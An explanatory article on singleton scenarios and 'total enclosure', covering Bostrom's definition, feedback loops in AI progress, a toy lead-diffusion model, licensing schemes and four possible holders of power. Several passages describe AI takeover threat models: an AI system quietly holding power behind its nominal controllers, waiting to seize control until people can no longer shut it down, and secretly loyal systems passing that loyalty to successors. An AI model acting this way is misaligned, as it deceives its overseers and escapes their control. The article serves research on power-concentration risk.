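# Singleton scenarios of total enclosure: AI that improves AI, control of compute and energy, and automated enforcement

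## What a singleton is and what total enclosure adds

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at its highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the word from set theory, where it means a set with one member, and applied it to the long-term future of humanity. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use it for the possibility that the first builder of a sufficiently capable system, or the system itself, gains an authority that nobody else can challenge. Total enclosure is one way such an authority might arise and last. Under total enclosure, a single holder (a person, a company, a government, an alliance or an AI system) controls AI development, computing hardware, energy and the means of enforcement together, and no rival can start or survive without its permission.

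### Bostrom's definition

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) ascribes two powers to the agency at the top of a singleton. It can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It can also exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

Size does not determine whether something is a singleton. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach of it, because they might one day threaten it. Two singletons could exist in distant parts of the universe if neither could ever affect the other.

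Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a superintelligent machine so powerful that no other entity could threaten it or thwart its plans. He also imagined a moral code that tells its followers to favour one another. Once enough people live by the code, and can monitor and enforce it, holdouts do better by joining, so the code may spread to everyone. If it is also detailed enough to steer all of world society towards common goals, it counts as a singleton, even though it has no capital and no ruler. A world in which all advanced cultures had independently arrived at the same values would also count. This stretches the word "agency" a long way, as Bostrom acknowledged, and one could object that a code nobody can amend does not decide anything.

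The concept is therefore much wider than world government, which is only one type of singleton. A singleton need not impose uniformity or interfere constantly. Bostrom compared the inside of a singleton to a liberal democracy, where many people pursue their own goals, and he thought a machine singleton might enforce a few background conditions so discreetly that its inhabitants hardly noticed it. LessWrong's *Singleton*, an encyclopedia entry on a web forum about AI and rationality, also covers the possibility that a singleton destroys the civilisation it has taken over.

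What all these arrangements share, in Bostrom's account, is the ability to solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, that many independent powers may be unable to solve. That is a statement about ability, and he was explicit that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. (He saw serious advantages in a good one and warned that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it.)

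Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. He called the question open but thought the hypothesis "more likely true than not". One of his reasons was the historical trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies, which would end in a single unit if it continued. He also pointed to technologies that might help a singleton form, including surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI, though he granted that wider use of cryptography might make a centralised one harder to form. The historical argument is the weaker of the two, because every earlier step left several competing units at the top, so history contains no example of the final step to one. The hypothesis also has no date, so it could be true and have no bearing on this century.

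Bostrom described two broad routes to a singleton. Support for a single authority might grow gradually, perhaps after a catastrophe, as the League of Nations and the United Nations grew out of the world wars. Or one agency might gain a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology and use that lead to stop everyone else from catching up. Total enclosure belongs mostly to the second route, although an alliance of governments could reach it by agreement.

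### How large a lead is decisive

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called that kind of lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) gives a stricter, more testable definition, in which the leader has an effective countermeasure against every possible move by its opponents. The EA Forum's entry on the term (2020) notes that the advantage is always relative to the opponents of the time. An army with modern rifles might have conquered the world in the year 1000 but could not do so today.

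Clear historical cases are hard to find. Readers of Bostrom's book debated two candidates in the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group. One reader proposed the Spanish conquests in America, where a few hundred men twice brought down large empires. Others answered that disease was a major cause and that many local allies joined the Spaniards. The first reader also suggested that the United States could have dominated the world in the first years after 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs. A sceptic replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, and would more likely have overrun the rest of Europe than surrendered. Grace thought American domination plausible but noted that the United States was already a large fraction of the world, and that a small group within it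 would have found domination much harder.

The obvious obstacle to a singleton today is nuclear retaliation. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a critique of racing to build superintelligence, argues that such a system would give its first developer a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a similar distinction. An AI-enabled cyberweapon that could wreck a rival's infrastructure would be a sweeping advantage, but the rival would still have its deterrent. The paper ranks this below a "strategic monopoly" on power, which would leave every rival's fate subject to one state's will.

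A leader with the advantage does not have a singleton until it uses that advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the most direct use, shutting down all other AI programmes by threat or military force. A human government might hold back. One commenter in the reading group doubted that the United States would have gambled on even odds of world supremacy or destruction. Bostrom argued that such restraints would be weaker for an AI system. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) disputes both steps, arguing that a power with superintelligence may never gain a large enough lead, and that one that does will not necessarily want to rule.

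### Other terms

The usual reason for expecting a sudden lead is an intelligence explosion. The British mathematician Irving John Good coined the phrase in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which bibliographies date to 1965 or 1966. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* reproduces the central passage. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine, which could design an even better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

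Good described a single machine, while recent work describes a process. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. For example, an AI system might find a way to train its successor with half the hardware, and the successor might find the next such saving in half the time. The paper, whose many co-authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, concludes that the productivity gains from automated AI research have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion but are probably approaching it. Neither definition requires a single winner. Several companies could go through the process side by side, leaving the balance between them roughly unchanged.

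Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI systems, together with the chips and data centres that supply it. Researchers also use the term "effective compute", which accounts for improvements in software. If a laboratory halves the processing its training method needs, it doubles its effective compute without buying more chips.

Diffusion is the spread of a leader's technology to others through trade, publication, copying, hiring or theft. For example, an engineer might leave the leading laboratory for a competitor and take her know-how with her. Fast diffusion makes a decisive lead temporary. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that if transformative AI spread through economies as gradually as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the leading state would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage. Chan and colleagues list diffusion among the things that could preserve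 checks on power.

Lock-in is an event after which an important, previously uncertain feature of the long-term future is very unlikely to change. Suppose that a world government had its constitution enforced by machines that nobody could retrain or switch off. Whatever the constitution contained on that day, good or bad, would probably still be in force centuries later. Bostrom thought that a singleton might be permanently stable if its security technology developed in the right way, which is why lock-in and singletons so often appear together. The two ideas are separate, though, because a singleton could fall after ten years, and people can lock in a feature of the world without a singleton.

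### The four things under control

Bostrom's definition of a singleton covers what the agency at the top can do, but not how it gained that ability. Total enclosure adds specific means: AI that improves AI, control of compute and energy, and automated enforcement. "Total enclosure" is a descriptive label, not an established term.

The holder controls AI development when it decides who may train the most capable systems and who may use them. If an intelligence explosion is possible, this control could be the source of the holder's whole lead. In the same reading-group discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano described an extreme case in which AI research suddenly becomes most of what matters in the economy. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources might then hold 90% after the revaluation, though he thought this was not too likely. Even then, a developer that rents its hardware can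 lose access to it. Chan and colleagues want governments and data-centre operators to prepare ways of pausing specific AI research workloads, and a company that owned nothing but highly capable models would have little defence against such a pause.

Compute is the input that one actor can most easily withhold from another, for reasons given in the United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025). Frontier AI needs enormous computing resources, and the amount used for training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large data centres are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. Chips are physical objects that a seller can refuse to deliver, whereas anyone with a copy of an algorithm can make another. Some countries already enforce export controls on key hardware.

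Yet a company that made every advanced chip in the world would still not be secure. It could set the price and choose its customers, but it would have no police or army. The government of the country where it had its factories could regulate it, break it up or take the factories. Christiano thought an economically dominant firm was significantly more likely to lose its assets to force than to get away with stealing the world's resources. He reasoned that a team with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries if it became a thousand times more productive. That budget is now out of date. Chan and colleagues report that frontier AI companies are deploying more capital, as a share of American output, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined, so they would need a much smaller productivity gain to match that team. They would still be vulnerable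 to seizure as long as someone else controlled the soldiers.

Energy matters because data centres need electricity, so whoever can disconnect them can stop everything that runs inside. A monopoly on power stations would give its owner only this ability to halt other people's AI systems. The owner would have no AI systems of its own and would face the same governments as the chipmaker.

Enforcement covers surveillance, policing, military force and administration, the means by which a ruler gets people to comply. States already have these, but they have always needed many people to operate them, any of whom might refuse. Chan and colleagues think that automating key state functions could reduce how much human cooperation someone needs to seize or consolidate power. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that AI-driven surveillance might make a totalitarian regime unshakable. But a state with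 machine police and no chip industry would still depend on its suppliers, and an export ban would leave it with ageing machines while its rivals bought new ones.

In each of these cases an outsider uses something the monopolist lacks. Total enclosure means that no such outsider is left. The holder does not need to own every laboratory and power station, because licensing them has the same effect if it can revoke the licences at will. The holder could be a democratic federation, if it licensed all AI development and commanded the only effective armed force. Bostrom's self-enforcing moral code would not count as total enclosure, because nobody holds it.

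The parts of this scenario are studied in separate literatures. The concept of a singleton comes from philosophy. Economists and AI researchers study whether AI can speed up its own development, specialists in compute governance study chips and data centres, and writers on security study deterrence and the seizure of power. Evidence that one company could pull ahead in AI is not evidence that it could command an army, and the combination could fail even if each part were possible on its own.

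There are three main positions on where this leads. Some hold that whoever gains one of the four things can use it to gain the others. Others expect power to stay divided, because technology spreads and rivals resist. Still others argue that the world needs a single authority to survive its own technology, despite the danger of building one. They disagree about whether AI that improves AI gives one developer a lasting lead, whether one actor can control the chips and the energy, and whether a single country or company could outgrow the rest of the world. They also disagree about whether machines can replace the people who carry out a ruler's orders, and about how long such a system could last.

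## The case that control over AI becomes self-reinforcing

Rivals have usually caught up with the inventors of a new technology. Anyone who thinks AI will be different has to explain why a lead would grow and why the technology would not leak to everyone else. The argument for a self-reinforcing lead is that the leader could use AI both to extend the lead and to stop the leak. The strongest form of this argument has six steps. Some are claims that something is feasible, and the others are predictions that somebody will do it and succeed.

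1. AI systems can do much of the work of improving AI, so a developer with better systems can improve them faster. (Feasibility)
2. The leader will earn more than its rivals, and its systems will design better chips and power plants. It will turn the money and the designs into more compute and electricity. (Prediction)
3. The extra compute and electricity will widen the lead faster than rivals can copy what the leader does. (Prediction)
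4. Machines can do the work of soldiers, police and officials, so a ruler can manage without people who might refuse an order. (Feasibility)
5. The leader will gain control of such machines and use them to stop rivals from building competing systems. (Prediction)
6. With its rivals blocked, the leader will no longer lose its advantage to copying, hiring or theft. (Prediction)

The feasibility claims make the scenario worth studying but don't show that it is likely. If, for example, each of the four predictions had a 70% chance of coming true once the earlier ones had, the chance of all four coming true would be about 24%. But the scenario could also come about in other ways. A government already has police and an army, so it could seize the leading company and skip most of the commercial steps.

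### Who holds which steps

Few writers defend the whole chain, and most defend their part of it only as a possibility. Bostrom accepted the step in which the leader blocks rivals, especially in technologies essential to its own security, but he did not describe a self-reinforcing loop. In his 2005 note, the leader's advantage comes from a breakthrough and need not grow. He also did not assume that everyone would submit. He wrote that enlightened resistance may make a singleton less likely to form if its costs and risks outweigh its benefits.

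*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that once AI systems do most AI research, progress depends only on how good those systems are, so any gap between the leader and the rest can only widen. The paper cites versions of this idea from people close to the industry. In a fundraising document reported by TechCrunch, the AI company Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought it plausible that a lead of only months could be decisive. The paper does not endorse the doctrine, and notes that a state that won such a race might not remain stable internally.

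The claim that the gap "can only widen" is too strong, because a rival eight months behind may have equally capable systems eight months later, and then it speeds up too. Whether the gap grows in the meantime depends on whether it is measured in time or in size. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives a toy example in which two economies follow the same accelerating path, with size e^(t²) at time t, but one is one unit of time ahead. The leader's economy is about 20 times larger at t = 1 and about 150 times larger at t = 2. Under ordinary exponential growth (e^t), the ratio would have stayed at about 2.7. A fixed head start can therefore become an enormous difference in size, but only while growth keeps accelerating.

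MacAskill and Moorhouse list several ways AI could concentrate power. A dictator with a loyal automated army and bureaucracy would no longer need supporters. Someone inside or outside the government might take over an automated military through a cyberattack or hidden instructions, and a company at the technological frontier might build a new one. If income shifts from labour to capital, the owners of capital would pull further ahead and others would find it harder to catch up through work. Whoever holds a temporary lead could also buy up the best sites for power generation, secure scarce minerals, build solar farms on the high seas or in space, file patents on an unprecedented scale and shape regulation in their own favour.

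The paper argues that advanced AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. It is much less definite about who ends up in charge, and presents concentrated power as one risk on a long list that includes new weapons and loss of control to AI systems. It also describes ways to reduce the risk of concentrated power now, such as spreading data centres and the semiconductor supply chain across democratic countries.

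Rose Hadshar comes closest to accepting all six steps. In *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, she argues that automation lets small groups do what once took a large workforce, and that the first project to automate AI research might pull far ahead of everyone else. Power could then become concentrated through the seizure of existing institutions, through wealth, or because most people can no longer tell what is going on. Each of these makes the others easier. For example, wealth buys political influence, and control of a government makes it easier to amass wealth.

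Hadshar illustrates this with an invented company, Apex AI, whose systems become as good as human scientists at research in 2029. Its competitors, including some in China, begin their own intelligence explosions within months. The American government, afraid of losing to China, merges all domestic AI development under a council of officials and executives. Apex uses its early lead to get three of the nine seats, and it supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. The president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex and a partner 60% of the country's AI compute, but the council's economic models predict collapse and the proposal fails. By 2035 the executives could seize control openly but see no need to, because their systems draft most of the proposals and evaluate the options.

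In the story, Apex never leads by more than a few months. It wins by using that lead to gain a position inside the state that its competitors cannot take away. This is more believable than a laboratory defeating the world's armies, but it also makes the outcome depend heavily on the government's choices.

Hadshar calls the economic routes "quite speculative" and gives reasons why power might remain distributed by default. The ceiling on AI's abilities may be low, an intelligence explosion may fizzle, and people who hold power today will fight to keep it. Would-be rulers may not dare to use AI systems that they worry will turn on them. She also points out that seizing one institution, even the most powerful government in the world, would not by itself give anyone control over all the important decisions. She still thinks the probability of extreme power concentration is high enough to be very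 concerning.

Accounts differ on which part of the argument matters most. *Extreme power concentration a map and research directions*, a post on the LessWrong forum, names two drivers, the automation of labour and runaway AI research, and treats the first as more important. If that is right, power could become concentrated even without a large gap between AI developers, because whoever owned the machines would need nobody else. The post assumes that AI systems reliably obey their operators, which its author admits is a lot to assume.

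### What flows round each loop

The software loop, which drives an intelligence explosion, is the fastest. More efficient algorithms let the same chips run more and better AI researchers, who improve the algorithms again. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* argues that the loop sustains itself if doubling research effort, with the number of chips fixed, at least doubles the quality of the algorithms. Each doubling then leads to the next until some other limit intervenes. The article cites an estimate by Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research institute, that the most likely result is three years of progress in one. The number of AI systems that a given set of chips can run has been more than tripling every year. At that rate, three years of progress would turn ten million AI workers into about 270 million.

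Even this loop takes time to complete. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, assumes half a year between an improvement in AI and its effect on further research. He defines a reproduction number for improvements, similar to the one epidemiologists use for infections. It is the boost that an improvement gives to research, multiplied by the share of that boost that survives testing and deployment, and divided by the rate at which further progress becomes harder. If the number is above one, each improvement leads to larger ones, and if it is below one, the effect dies away.

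The delay also limits how fast an advantage can grow: it can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each cycle, however much research a laboratory does. If the number is two and the cycle lasts six months, the advantage can at most double every six months. The loop weakens as the remaining discoveries become harder, and Burtsev expects it to fade within any one research paradigm unless a new breakthrough creates more room for improvement. Nobody has measured his quantities directly, though researchers have estimated the returns to past work on algorithms.

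In the chip loop, the owner of AI chips spends the revenue they earn on more chips, which run more AI systems and train better ones. According to 80,000 Hours, a chip costs about $2 an hour to run, and might earn $20 or even $200 an hour if it could do a knowledge worker's job. 80,000 Hours considers the evidence for this loop stronger than the evidence for the software loop, because the compute available to frontier companies has been growing three to four times a year and their revenue four to five times. But the chip loop is slower, and people who think chips and robots will drive most of the change usually expect it to take five to 20 years. The loop would slow if electricity or factory capacity ran short, or if a supplier or government refused to sell, and it would stop when another chip no longer earned back its cost.

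These industry-wide growth figures do not show that any one company is increasing its lead. If every developer buys chips out of its own rising revenue, the industry can grow explosively while the gap between first and second stays the same. The chip loop widens a lead only if the leader earns more from each chip than its rivals do, or can get chips that they cannot.

Robots could extend the loop to the rest of the economy. MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose that a robot costs $100,000, brings in $250,000 a year and needs $25,000 a year for electricity, maintenance and other costs. It would pay for itself in less than six months. An owner who reinvested all the income could double the number of robots about twice a year, if factories could build them that fast. Planning rules and environmental regulations would slow this down. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that authoritarian countries might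 grow faster than democracies because they can ignore such rules and force a higher savings rate.

In the enforcement loop, control of today's machines secures control of tomorrow's. A ruler whose automated police can suppress opposition also decides who trains the next generation of automated police. Hadshar describes a hidden version, in which developers make an AI system secretly loyal to themselves and that system then passes the loyalty on to the successors it helps to build. (She and two co-authors develop the idea in a report on AI-enabled coups.)

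Nobody can say how long this loop takes, because it depends on when armies and ministries hand their work to machines. Hadshar cites a forecast on the website Metaculus of a 30% chance that a G20 country will field a fully autonomous lethal weapon system by 2030. The loop breaks if the machines obey the law instead of a person, or if auditors discover whom they really serve. But auditors may not get enough access, and a company far ahead of everyone else could build systems that no outsider has the tools to inspect.

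Influence over information could also reinforce itself. As events speed up, people come to rely on AI advisers, most of which come from the leading companies. If the advice is slightly biased towards the companies' interests, even by accident, the public will be slower to notice that power is shifting and to object. The companies then grow, and more people use their advisers. Hadshar calls this the least studied part of the problem. Transparency about what AI systems can do and who is using them would weaken the loop, if enough people still had a source they trusted.

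The spread of AI to competitors works against all of these loops. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of the idea that countries must deregulate AI to win a race, argues that a durable lead is an unproven assumption. It says advantages in AI erode quickly, mainly because computing becomes more efficient, which lets followers match the leader's work at a much lower cost. Hadshar wants AI laboratories to have better security because outsiders and disloyal employees could otherwise tamper with their systems. She accepts that this would also slow the spread of AI to competitors and so concentrate power somewhat, but she expects it to reduce concentration overall.

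### A small model of lead and diffusion

A one-line equation shows what happens when these forces meet. It is an illustration devised here, with values that nobody has measured. Let L be the leader's lead in months, meaning the time the nearest rival would need to reach the leader's present position. Then

dL/dt = a + (b − d)L

where t is time in months. The term a is the leader's initial speed advantage, such as a more talented staff, and it adds to the lead whatever the lead already is. The term b is how much each month of lead speeds the leader up, through all the loops together. The term d is the rate of diffusion, the fraction of the lead that leaks away each month.

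If d is larger than b, the lead settles at a/(d − b). A smaller lead grows toward that level, and a larger one shrinks because diffusion takes away more than the leader gains. If b is larger than d, the lead grows faster and faster without settling.

Suppose that a = 0.5, b = 0.10 and d = 0.15. Each month, a leader who is ten months ahead gains half a month from its speed advantage and one month from the loops, but loses one and a half months to diffusion, so the lead stays at ten months. Now suppose that the leader gains the power to enforce its will. It closes rival data centres and stops its engineers from leaving, which cuts d to 0.05. In the first month after this change, the leader still gains one and a half months but loses half a month. The solution of the equation is L = 20e^(0.05t) − 10, so after two years the lead is about 56 months.

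The result depends on the loops as well as on enforcement. Suppose someone else controls the chips and the leader cannot turn its advantage into more compute, so b is only 0.02. The table compares the four combinations, keeping a at 0.5.

| | Normal diffusion (d = 0.15) | Diffusion cut by enforcement (d = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Leader cannot buy more compute (b = 0.02) | Settles at about 4 months | Settles at about 17 months |
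| Leader can buy more compute (b = 0.10) | Settles at 10 months | Never settles; grows from 10 to about 56 months in two years |

With these values, enforcement and access to compute each increase the leader's lead, but the lead runs away only with both. If b were above 0.15, the loop would run away without enforcement, and if the blockade were perfect (d = 0), even a weak loop would run away slowly. In general, the stronger the loops are, the less enforcement the leader needs.

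The leader also has to keep enforcing the blockade. If it failed after those two years and d returned to 0.15, the lead would shrink from 56 months to about 24 in the following two years. But if the blockade held, a ten-month lead would still grow to about 33 months in two years even if the leader lost its original speed advantage (a = 0).

### A published model with more moving parts

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, models the same contest in much more detail. The model has two economic blocs, a leader and a follower, with separate gaps between them in AI quality, AI use and hardware. The follower can narrow a gap by copying and investing, but the gaps also widen one another. Better AI is worth using more widely, developers learn from wider use how to improve it, and the extra income pays for hardware.

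Use improves an AI system's quality, and better quality extends its use. When hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly, the leader's advantage keeps growing if the rates of these two effects, multiplied together, exceed the product of the rates at which the gaps in quality and use would close by themselves. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel, and it works even when knowledge steadily spreads to the follower. In his model, an intelligence explosion is therefore sufficient but not necessary for lasting economic dominance.

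A lead can meet this condition and still grow slowly. Suppose that both gaps would close on their own at 14% a year, which halves them in about five years, and that both feedback rates are 15%. The lead reinforces itself, since 0.15 × 0.15 is larger than 0.14 × 0.14. But it grows by only about 1% a year and takes some 70 years to double, which gives the follower a long time to respond.

In the model, scarce hardware slows the leader by limiting how widely it can use its AI. But if the leader's higher income lets it add capacity faster than the follower can, scarcity also becomes a barrier that keeps the follower out. Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions and found two kinds of outcome: either the follower catches up, or even a modest lead compounds into extreme dominance. The follower's efforts work much better while the gap is small. They can delay or prevent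 dominance that comes from accumulated income and hardware, but they generally achieve little against an intelligence explosion already under way.

This supports the economic half of the six-step argument and leaves the other half alone. There are no police or armies in the model, and Sytsma distinguishes the capacity to dominate from the political intention to do so. He also assumes that AI can replace human labour completely in his main analysis, and that it works reliably and stays under control. (In an appendix he relaxes the assumption about labour and finds that dominance is still possible.)

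### What the small model leaves out

The length of a lead in months is a poor measure of power. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, the head start stays the same while the gap in size becomes enormous, so the equation could understate the leader's advantage when growth is accelerating. It could also overstate the advantage, because a country 56 months behind might still have working nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that very advanced AI might give its owner a decisive advantage over rivals with today's systems, but not over rivals whose systems are only slightly behind.

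The equation also keeps b and d constant regardless of the size of the lead. In reality, research may get harder, which would lower b, and a follower far behind has more to copy, which could raise d. Sytsma considers a change of this kind to his own model and concludes that the lead, instead of growing without limit, would settle at a very large but finite size. That gap may still be enough to keep a rival from ever competing.

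The equation includes only one rival, which cooperates with nobody. Burtsev compares three closed laboratories with three developers who share their improvements. The closed group first reaches superintelligence after about 16.5 years and the open group after about 12.6, even though he assumes that the open group puts in 20% less research effort and that none of its members could sustain the loop alone. His numbers are illustrative too, but they suggest that a leader who seals itself off may lose improvements it would have received from others. Cutting d might then lower b as well, and rivals who pooled their work could catch up unless the leader could stop them.

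Rivals would also act while the leader tried to cut d. *Against racing to AGI* warns that countries afraid of being left behind may turn to sabotage or even military strikes, and the equation has no term for a destroyed data centre. Nor does it show how a developer with a ten-month lead could close laboratories in its own country, where the government commands the police, let alone in a country with its own army. The equation simply lowers d from 0.15 to 0.05, though that reduction is the hardest part of the argument to establish.

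## How total enclosure would work in practice

To keep its technology from spreading, a holder would have to refuse people chips, grid connections and permission to train models every day. Total enclosure would therefore look much like a licensing system, with registers, inspectors, and police or soldiers ready to stop anyone who went ahead without a licence.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has published one detailed design for such a system, although it wants to prevent a single ruler. Its *AI 2040* (2026) proposes that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040 under a scheme called Plan A. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how the scheme would work. Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories can make them, so the two governments would order them all to supply only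 licensed customers, and would send auditors to check. Large data centres are hard to hide because each uses as much electricity as a power plant produces, and inspectors would use sales records to find most of the remaining chips. The chips would go to licensed data centres that both governments could inspect. Companies could still train and sell models there, but only up to a capability ceiling, which the two governments would raise together.

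Plan A is not total enclosure, because it divides control between two wary governments and leaves several companies in business. But its registers and inspectors would work just as well under a single authority, so if one government took over the other's share, the system below the top level could stay the same.

### Four possible holders

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar described two kinds of people who might use AI to seize power. One is the head of an AI company who makes its systems secretly loyal to himself. If the company is far enough ahead, it becomes one of the few that can supply governments, and important military and administrative systems then serve a person outside the government. That person could order the systems to take over, or have them follow some orders and ignore others. The other is a head of state who pushes developers to train government and military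 systems to obey him instead of the constitution. If he later cancels an election, the systems help him do it.

An alliance of states could rule through licences like those in Plan A. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario about OpenBrain, an invented company that automates AI research. In one of its two endings, an AI system holds power.

No such arrangement exists yet, so the table describes a plausible version for each holder.

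| Holder | Who decides | Who runs the data centres | Who supplies power | Who enforces | Where it is weakest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Its chief executive or a few executives | The company | Its own plants, and utilities that the state regulates | Government machines that secretly obey the company | The state can seize it until officials depend on its systems |
| Head of state | One person | Companies under state orders | Utilities under state orders | Police, military and administrative systems loyal to the ruler | Foreign suppliers can cut it off, and officials can refuse orders until machines replace them |
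| Alliance of states | A council of governments | Licensed companies, which every member can inspect | Each member's own utilities | Inspectors, backed by the members' armed forces | A member can leave or cheat |
| AI system | The system, whatever its supervisors believe | The system, at first through the company that built it | At first human utilities, later plants that its robots build | Drones, robots, and officials who follow its advice | People can switch it off until it has its own factories and weapons |

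The company has the AI but no force, while the head of state has force but depends on technology from other people, some of them abroad. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research firm Rhodium Group, compares China with the G7 countries and their partners. It finds that China is dominant in critical raw materials and ahead in energy, the G7 group is dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure, and the two are level in AI models. An American president who wanted to enclose the world would therefore still need Chinese minerals, and a Chinese leader would need foreign chips.

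An alliance that includes the suppliers avoids some of these shortages, but alliances break up. Alexander points out that the main nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely two years.

An AI system has a different problem because it starts out on somebody else's hardware. In *AI 2027*, the system could plausibly launch a coup by December 2027, but it waits because people could probably still shut it down. An AI system could also hold power unnoticed behind any of the other three holders. Executives who think they command a loyal machine workforce would not actually be in control if that workforce had its own aims.

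### A rival looks for a way in

Suppose that a single authority controls self-improving AI, compute, energy and automated enforcement, and that an engineer wants to train a model to compete with the authority's own. She first applies for a licence, but the office that controls AI development refuses because her model would exceed the capability ceiling. An established company might also be stopped. In one ending of *AI 2027*, the American president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the advanced AI projects of the five companies trailing OpenBrain.

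She decides to go ahead anyway and looks for chips, but the authority controls compute. A manufacturer that sold to her would lose its licence, and auditors count the chips that leave the factory. Used chips are registered too. According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% is an estimate of what a whole state might hide, and the group calculates that even a state with that much hardware would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog quotes the group's estimate that a covert project would have less than a 10% chance of both staying hidden and moving fast enough. These figures come from advocates of the plan and nobody has tested them, but a lone engineer would be in a much worse position than a state.

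If she finds some chips, she has to power them. The utility will not connect a large site without a data-centre licence, and it reports unusual demand to the energy regulator. She could run a small cluster from her own generator, but that is unlikely to produce a competitive model.

Anyone starting an illegal AI project would struggle to hire skilled people, because most of them work in licensed laboratories and the authority can prosecute those who leave to join her. They may also be less useful than she hopes, since by September 2027 in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's own researchers can barely follow what their AI systems are doing. She needs AI labour more, but the best of it runs in the authority's data centres, and a licensed system would refuse the job. In the scenario, OpenBrain's systems have instructions not to assist with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future AIs. An old, openly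 published model would have no such instructions, but it would need chips and would be years out of date.

Data is the hardest input for the authority to withhold, because copies of the public internet exist in many places and an outsider can train on one of them. But she cannot get newer material, such as exercises generated by earlier models and records of AI systems at work, because it stays inside the licensed data centres.

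A challenger with plenty of money can do little with it if nobody may sell her compute. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar argues that AI will make it much easier to turn money into labour, because an owner can run more copies of a system instead of recruiting and organising people. But running those copies requires compute, and investors who understand that she can't buy any will not give her more money. An authority that controls who can buy compute therefore hardly needs to control the banks.

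Police action would be the last stage of enforcement. Most would-be rivals would give up long before a raid, so the authority could be very effective while rarely using force. If a rival did build a working system, the authority could seize the hardware and close the site.

She might still succeed if she found a training method that needed very little hardware, because most of these refusals would then stop mattering. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought that researchers would probably discover and publish such a method unless governments restricted communication between them. Another replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute, so a small laboratory was unlikely to find it. A member of the project pointed out that Plan A does try to slow algorithmic progress. The member was open to stricter limits on what researchers may share,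 but warned that they would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI. A holder who shared the first reader's worry would have to watch researchers as well as data centres.

### How little surveillance might suffice

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give a short list of what a holder would have to watch for. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), they consider an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance in a world where AI can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. It might need only enough surveillance to prevent others from

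- building weapons of mass destruction,
- building an institution of similar economic or military strength, or
- leaving its domain by settling uninhabited parts of space.

Each item on the list is a way an outsider could escape the institution's supremacy, by destroying the institution, outgrowing it or getting out of its reach. The list does not include criticism, religion, private life or ordinary crime. A holder who restricted only what is on the list could let people say and do almost anything that did not involve dangerous biology, large computers or rockets.

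The surveillance would also be cheap. Today a government that wants to watch everyone has to recruit, pay and monitor the people who do the watching. A dominant institution could instead build loyal AI systems that far outnumber all the humans and all the disloyal AI systems.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim only that this is feasible. They assume that the institution is already dominant; a holder still fighting for control would have to watch far more. They also assume that the institution's AI systems are loyal, which nobody yet knows how to ensure, though they suspect that enough time and effort would produce a solution.

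How much enforcement the three purposes require also depends on technology. If building a dangerous pathogen takes a large laboratory, inspectors can visit the large laboratories, but they would have to monitor homes if a kitchen and an AI adviser were enough. Alexander raises the same problem for AI. Once a university-sized cluster can train a dangerous model, anyone could be hiding one, and he thinks preventing this indefinitely could require "authoritarian-seeming interventions".

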